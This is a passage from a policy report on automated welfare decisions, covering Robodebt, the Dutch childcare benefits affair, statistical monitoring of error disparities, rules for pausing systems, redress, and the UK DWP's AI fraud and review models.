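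Some advocates of agents propose matching people only with others whose agents have similar ability. In Project Deal's mixed markets, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, although the goods may have differed. Matching could prevent some of these losses, but people with weak agents could then trade only with one another, with fewer goods and buyers. Matching also can't stop a weak agent from accepting a contract that loses money, and it doesn't help the cleaner, who has to deal with the office's system however capable it is.

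Instead of using rival agents, both sides could share a single model. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) puts a model in a neutral role where it has to learn each party's interests from a short conversation and apply them. A tenant and a landlord might use one to agree on how to repay late rent, and neither would gain by buying a better agent. A neutral model suits a benefit claim less well, because the cleaner's entitlement isn't something to compromise on.

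### A staffed channel without AI

Some people will not use any agent, however good or cheap. In *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, an opinion article about Connecticut, Scott (2026) objects that digital access requires a working phone, an internet connection, the right language, digital skills and time. A public agent can help with language and skills, but it can't give people a working phone or time off work. Others may have good reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to discuss an illness or a violent partner with software.

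People with weaker AI agents or none need a staff member who can take their claim by telephone, at a counter or on a home visit, and act on it. A receptionist who types a claimant's answers into the same form and reads out the same refusal adds very little. The staff member should be able to accept a letter from an employer, correct a record and pass a doubtful case to someone with authority to decide it.

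The public agent reduces the staff time this takes. In the example above, 1,000 of the 2,000 people entitled to the supplement have no private agent. Half of them take up the public agent, which leaves 500 without one. At an hour each, staff would need 500 hours a year to help them all, about a quarter of a full-time job. The real figure would be higher, because the people who remain are likely to have the most complicated cases.

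When fewer people call, managers may decide to close the telephone line or cut its staff until nobody answers. The office should set staffing by how long people wait, and publish waiting times and how many decisions are correct for each channel. If people who claim by telephone wait six weeks for what an AI agent obtains in a day, the office is still penalising them for not having one. It can start paying them provisionally, or move staff from the online queue to the telephone.

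## Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a system in use

A staff member who corrects a wrong refusal over the telephone helps one claimant. If the same fault is causing thousands of wrong refusals, the office also has to notice the pattern, stop the system and correct the earlier wrong decisions. Official inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands have described how governments failed to do this for years.

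### Australia's Robodebt scheme

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began piloting Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. A recipient's entitlement depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records mostly covered a whole year, so the software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's account of these steps.

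Suppose a student has no income for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, then works for 13 fortnights at $1,000 each. Suppose also that recipients may earn $100 a fortnight and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The software would average the student's income over the year to $500 a fortnight and calculate an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. This would create a debt of $2,600, although the student was entitled to every payment. Someone with a steady wage would not face this error, because their average would match their actual pay.

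The student then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old. If they didn't respond, the department could send debt collectors or take the money from a tax refund. It also deducted debts from the payments of people who were still on benefits.

Recipients saw the harm first. By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous appeals and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could correct that debt and keep using averages for everyone else. Only in November 2019 did the government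 announce that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, about $2,000 each, and in 2020 the government reached a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims (The New Daily, 2023). It has since scrapped or repaid most of the debts. Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that this doesn't compensate people for the stress. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

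### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2004, while the Dutch government was designing a new benefits system, its advisory body, the Council of State, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because exceptions would slow an administration that had to work like a machine. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report on its parliamentary inquiry, traces much of the later harm to the law's inflexibility.

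The tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare and, until 2011, could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. If it found an error, such as the parent not having paid their full contribution, it could set the allowance to zero and demand all of it back. A parent who had received €12,000 and left €300 of their contribution unpaid might owe €12,000. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, the parent couldn't arrange a personal repayment plan and had to pay in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €500 a month in this example.

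In 2013, the Dutch government intensified its checks after a Bulgarian gang obtained benefits with fake addresses. A self-learning model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, to select suspicious applications for officials to examine. The Dutch data protection authority later found that this use of citizenship was discriminatory between at least March 2016 and October 2018. A new team also pursued childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and the tax administration stopped payments to the agencies' customers before investigating individual parents.

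Several people with the power to ask questions saw signs of harm.

| Date | Who saw the harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Members of parliament, in a motion about parents at the childcare organisation De Appelbloesem | The approach did not change |
| August 2013 | Officials at the social affairs ministry, who thought full repayment a very severe penalty for uninformed parents | The demands continued |
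| December 2013 and June 2014 | The social affairs minister, in letters from victims | The ministry worked on a new funding system, which the government abandoned in 2018 |
| Late 2014 | The state secretary for finance, when officials described another case | He asked questions but kept the policy |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman, in a report on 232 families | The next state secretary regarded it as an isolated case |
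| October 2019 | The Council of State, in its role as a court | Its rulings ended the "all or nothing" approach |

The social affairs ministry set the policy and the tax administration collected the money, so each could treat the problem as partly the other's. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary for finance from 2014, received statistics on the anti-fraud team's results but no account of its methods or their effects on parents. The courts had also upheld the strict approach for years, and officials feared the cost and publicity of changing it.

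The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that total doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. Of the 722 families that had asked for help by January 2024, 23 had their children back home.

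### Faults of the software and faults of the policy

Robodebt's software did its arithmetic correctly. The people who designed the scheme chose to treat an estimate as proof of a debt and to make recipients disprove it. Using records of fortnightly pay would have corrected the amounts, but recipients would still have had to prove any errors in those records.

The Dutch model was itself flawed because it used nationality to decide whom to check. Removing nationality would have changed which parents were checked, but those with small errors would still have had to repay everything. Officials, not the model, cut off all the parents at a suspected agency. The parliamentary committee did not investigate the risk profiles, so its report can't show how many parents came under suspicion because of the model.

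Monitoring therefore has to cover how decisions affect people as well as whether they follow the rules. If staff had checked a sample of the Dutch demands against the rules as courts then applied them, they would have marked many of the harshest ones as correct.

### What to record and who should read it

An office should record these figures separately for each group, and each would have helped to expose one of the failures.

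| Record | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Share of debts or refusals that change when the person sends evidence | Averages that did not match recipients' real pay |
| Amount demanded, divided by the amount of the mistake | Dutch parents repaying a year's allowance for a small error |
| People flagged, and the share of them whom staff clear | Foreign nationals facing more needless checks |
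| People who never reply | Recipients who couldn't find old payslips |
| Days without payment, and people in debt collection | Harm that grows while the office investigates |

In the invented Dutch case, the demand was 40 times the unpaid contribution. Where the law allows, an office could require a senior official to approve any demand more than twice the size of the mistake. This would work as a hardship clause even if legislators had forgotten to include one.

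The manager who runs the system should read the figures every week, and so should a representative of claimants and someone outside the chain of command, such as an auditor. The minister needs a shorter monthly report that always shows the harm to each group next to the money saved. A minister who sees only the money recovered will think a cruel system is working well. Wiebes received the results without any account of the harm.

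### How long it takes to find a disparity

Suppose a national office refuses 5,000 claims a week, 4,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Staff re-examine a random 4% of them, or 160 from A and 40 from B. If 5% of refusals are wrong in A and 10% in B, the number of weeks the office needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

weeks = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/a + p₂(1 − p₂)/b] / d²

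Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in groups A and B, a and b are the number of checks per week in each group, and d is the difference between the error rates. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.0475/160 + 0.09/40) / 0.0025, which gives eight weeks, or about 320 checks from group B. Nearly 90% of the uncertainty comes from group B because its sample is small.

The office can therefore learn faster without doing more work if it moves some checks from A to B.

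| Weekly checks in A | Weekly checks in B | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | 8.0 |
| 130 | 70 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 140 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 160 | 5.5 |

If the office checked equal numbers of cases from both groups, it would reach the required number in the fifth week instead of the eighth. Group B has 50 more wrongful refusals a week than it would at group A's error rate, so over those three weeks 150 more people are wrongly refused. Checking many more cases from B than from A would also be slower than checking equal numbers, because the office would then know too little about A.

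Oversampling distorts the overall error rate unless the office corrects for it. In the equal samples, 7.5% of refusals would be wrong, but the true rate is 6% because group A makes up four-fifths of all refusals. Detecting a smaller gap, such as between error rates of 5% and 7%, would still take 22 weeks with equal samples, compared with 38 with the original ones.

Checking the results every week raises the chance of a false alarm. If the two groups' true error rates are equal and the office applies the 5% test at each of five weekly checks, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The office can use a stricter threshold at every check, which means it takes longer to detect a real difference, or it can accept more false alarms and make its first response mild.

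### When to pause and who may order it

A mild response can follow from a simple count. If the office checks 100 refusals from each group every week, it could stop automated refusals whenever ten or more in either group are wrong. At a true error rate of 5%, this would happen by chance about three times a year across both groups. At a rate of 10%, it would happen in more than half of all weeks. The office might combine this rule with others:

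| Result | Response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wrong refusals among 100 checks | Officials take over refusals while staff look for the cause | The duty manager, that day |
| A gap of five points that chance is unlikely to explain | The pause continues until a corrected version passes the pre-launch tests | A named official |
| A tribunal rejects the method, not just one result | The office stops using the method for everyone while it decides whether to appeal | The chief lawyer |
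| The same fault returns after a correction, or the gains no longer justify the harm | The office withdraws the system | The minister or council, with published reasons |

Robodebt most needed the rule about tribunals. That rule would sometimes stop a lawful method because one tribunal member had misunderstood the method, but a higher court could correct the mistake within months, whereas Robodebt continued for about three years after criticism became intense.

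Nobody who can order a pause should have a savings target that depends on the system. Robodebt began as a budget measure, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Dutch tax administration received €25 million for additional checks and had to recoup it every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. In both cases, a manager who stopped the system would have created a budget shortfall. The outside auditor should therefore be able to order a pause too, and restarting should require the named official's signature and a published test.

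Pausing the system can be less fair than leaving it running. If officials would wrongly refuse 12% of group B and the software wrongly refuses 10%, a pause makes things worse for that group. The cases that officials still decide from start to finish show whether this is likely. Automatic approvals can usually continue during a pause, so a false alarm takes up staff time but doesn't delay people with straightforward claims.

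### Cases during a pause

Stopping new refusals isn't enough if the office keeps collecting debts caused by the same fault. In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced a review of more than 200,000 overpayments of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. Its guidance had wrongly told staff how to average fluctuating earnings, so the case resembles Robodebt, although the fault was in the guidance rather than in software. DWP expects about 25,000 people, one in eight, to have their debts reduced or cancelled or to get money back. But the review will take about two years, and Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review* objects that DWP is still pursuing the same people during that time.

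DWP can argue that seven in eight of these people probably owe the full amount. That justifies collecting the money after the review, but not before it, because the government can wait two years for a few hundred pounds much more easily than a carer can.

An office should also limit how long it can suspend someone's payments on suspicion. Stevens's *Risky business* describes British claimants who went without benefits for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk. If staff can't confirm the suspected breach within a fixed time, such as ten working days, payments should resume automatically.

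### Reopening past decisions

Once the office knows the cause, it has to find everyone affected. In the example above, eight weeks of refusals include 800 wrong ones in group B and 1,600 in group A. The disparity alerted the office to the fault, but reopening only group B's files would leave two-thirds of the mistakes in place. The office should use its record of which version decided each claim to search all files for the fault itself, such as back pay in the wrong month.

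People shouldn't have to apply for this review, because those who gave up on an appeal probably wouldn't apply for a review either. DWP has shown that a large office can find and review past cases itself. After a court judgment about a disability benefit, it searched past claims and reviewed 350,000 of them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It made 48,000 payments totalling £270 million, an average of about £5,600. The review began in September 2021 and covered claims from as early as April 2016, so some people had waited more than five years by the time it started.

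An office can shorten the wait for people who lost their whole income or face debt collection by handling their cases first. It should pay the arrears as soon as it confirms each mistake, then assess other losses, such as an eviction.

### The UK's test of a model for choosing reviews

DWP now faces these questions with a new AI model, which it was testing in November 2026 to identify Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These Targeted Case Reviews began in 2022. By May 2025 the review team had assessed more than a million claims and reported savings of £1.35 billion, and the government has since extended the programme to 2031 (PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025)).

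A review can find that someone receives too little or too much, but it can also burden people whose claims are correct by making them prove their circumstances again. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme. They expect the programme to reach millions of people. At that scale, a model that selected one group twice as often as another would create a large disparity even if staff decided every case correctly.

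The best evidence on how DWP handles such disparities concerns an older model. Since 2021, the model has scored requests for advances, which are loans that help new claimants until their first payment. Staff then review the requests with high scores. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its first published fairness assessment, covers the following year.

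| Group, and comparison group | Likelihood of referral to staff | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times (not statistically significant) |
| Aged 16–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Couples, compared with single people | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
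| People who reported an illness, compared with others | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but made up only 0.1% of the data. The results for 55- to 65-year-olds are more worrying, because the model referred them much more often and was right much less often. Non-UK nationals were also more than twice as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred and then approved.

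DWP concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal. It promised to retrain the model but kept using it. Its safeguards are better than many. Staff don't see the score or know that the model made the referral, and they also receive randomly chosen low-risk requests. When staff approved a referred request, the typical delay was only one day. But DWP counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse the advance. If staff wrongly refuse more foreign nationals, the model will look more accurate for foreign nationals than it is.

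DWP also treats results as consistent when a group's referral and accuracy figures are both above 1 or both below 1. The result for couples is good by that standard. But if more than about 21% of single people's referrals were correct, a larger share of couples than of single people would have been referred and then cleared. Readers can't tell whether this happened, because the assessment gives only relative figures.

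A pause would probably have cost little. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is at most £32,000 a week, or about £260,000 over an eight-week pause. Fraudsters might have exploited the gap, and DWP says that its controls as a whole prevent much more fraud. Random checks, or the remaining controls alone, would be a better temporary replacement than the appointments DWP required before it had the model and its other data-driven controls. Every claimant had to attend one before receiving an advance, and going back to that would burden people who are ill or caring for children.

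### What outsiders cannot check

DWP tested for discrimination by age but not by race, sex or disability, because fewer than 70% of the people with high-risk requests had answered its equality questions. In evidence to MPs, Amnesty International objected that DWP may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination. The objection is fair, though low response rates are a good reason to distrust the answers DWP has. DWP could instead contact a random sample of claimants and explain why it needs the information.

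The claim that the model finds fraud about three times as well as a random sample is also hard to check. In its annex, DWP says that the comparison sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the model could appear at most twice as good, even if no low-risk request were fraudulent. DWP's figure is 2.9, so it must have meant something else. It may have meant that it sampled the same fraction of each group, but it doesn't explain.

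In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be literally true, since staff examine a flagged request before any investigation, but the reply gave none of the requested rates, so it doesn't show which groups the models select.

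DWP has reported similar problems while developing the new review model. Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials told MPs the AI intended for these reviews was biased, but still at an early stage. Before DWP expands the test, it should therefore publish the number of people selected in each group, the share of them whose payments were correct, and the result that would make it stop the test.

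### Ways to make someone responsible

The simplest arrangement is to name a responsible official, and DWP has a version of this. Its entry in the government's public register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists the head of DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the model's senior responsible owner. DWP also says there that it will retrain the model if performance drops significantly or an assessment finds disparities. But the entry sets no threshold for either, and no condition for switching the model off, so it would be hard to show that the official had failed to act when they should have.

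Public registers work better when governments make them compulsory. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 entries in the British register, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025, after the government made publication mandatory in 2024. However, DWP withheld 17 fields of its entry to avoid helping fraudsters. Withholding the exact inputs is reasonable, because they could help someone evade the model, but it is harder to see how a fraudster would use the number of requests the model scores. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, notes that people can challenge a refusal to release information under freedom of information law but have no similar way to challenge omissions from the register.

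Independent auditors can examine information that the public can't see. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported on its inspection of classified information about the advances model. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says that nationality isn't an input and that the safeguards are effective. The finding about inputs is useful, but other inputs can stand in for nationality, and DWP's figures show that the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The authority can't publish the details that would explain how it reconciled its findings with these figures. An auditor could at least publish error rates by group without revealing how the model works.

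Audit has had more effect when parliament followed it up. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had earlier refused to publish results from its trials. It promised to publish its analysis of bias after the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, criticised the department's understanding of machine learning (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The published assessment gave outsiders the evidence they needed to question the model. This took years, which is too slow to protect people whom a system is refusing now.

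There is much less evidence that supplier liability helps claimants. DWP's register entry lists no third party, so there may be no supplier to sue over the advances model. Indiana sued IBM over its failed welfare system, but money that a state recovers from a contractor doesn't automatically reach the families who lost benefits. A government may also hesitate to sue a company it can't replace. British MPs warned in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector depends on a few large technology providers. An agency that is liable for every decision in its name can pay claimants first, then recover the cost from the supplier under its contract.

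Compensation usually reaches people late. In January 2023, Dutch municipalities feared that redress for the childcare affair would take until 2030, according to headlines in NL Times' *childcare allowance*. According to another headline that month, children whom the affair hadn't harmed were also receiving thousands of euros. The government could avoid such payments by examining every family's case, but that would lengthen the wait for everyone else. A modest flat payment within weeks, followed by individual assessment of larger losses, would limit both problems.

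An office could also set the money aside before anyone complains, using the error rates from its random checks to calculate the amount. The national office in the earlier example wrongly refuses 300 claims a week. If it estimates that each mistake costs a claimant 1,500, it would put 450,000 a week into a compensation fund. A manager who reports that the software saves 400,000 a week would then have to report a loss of 50,000. Reducing group B's error rate to that of group A would prevent 50 of those mistakes and cut the weekly contribution by 75,000, which gives the manager a financial reason to fix the disparity.
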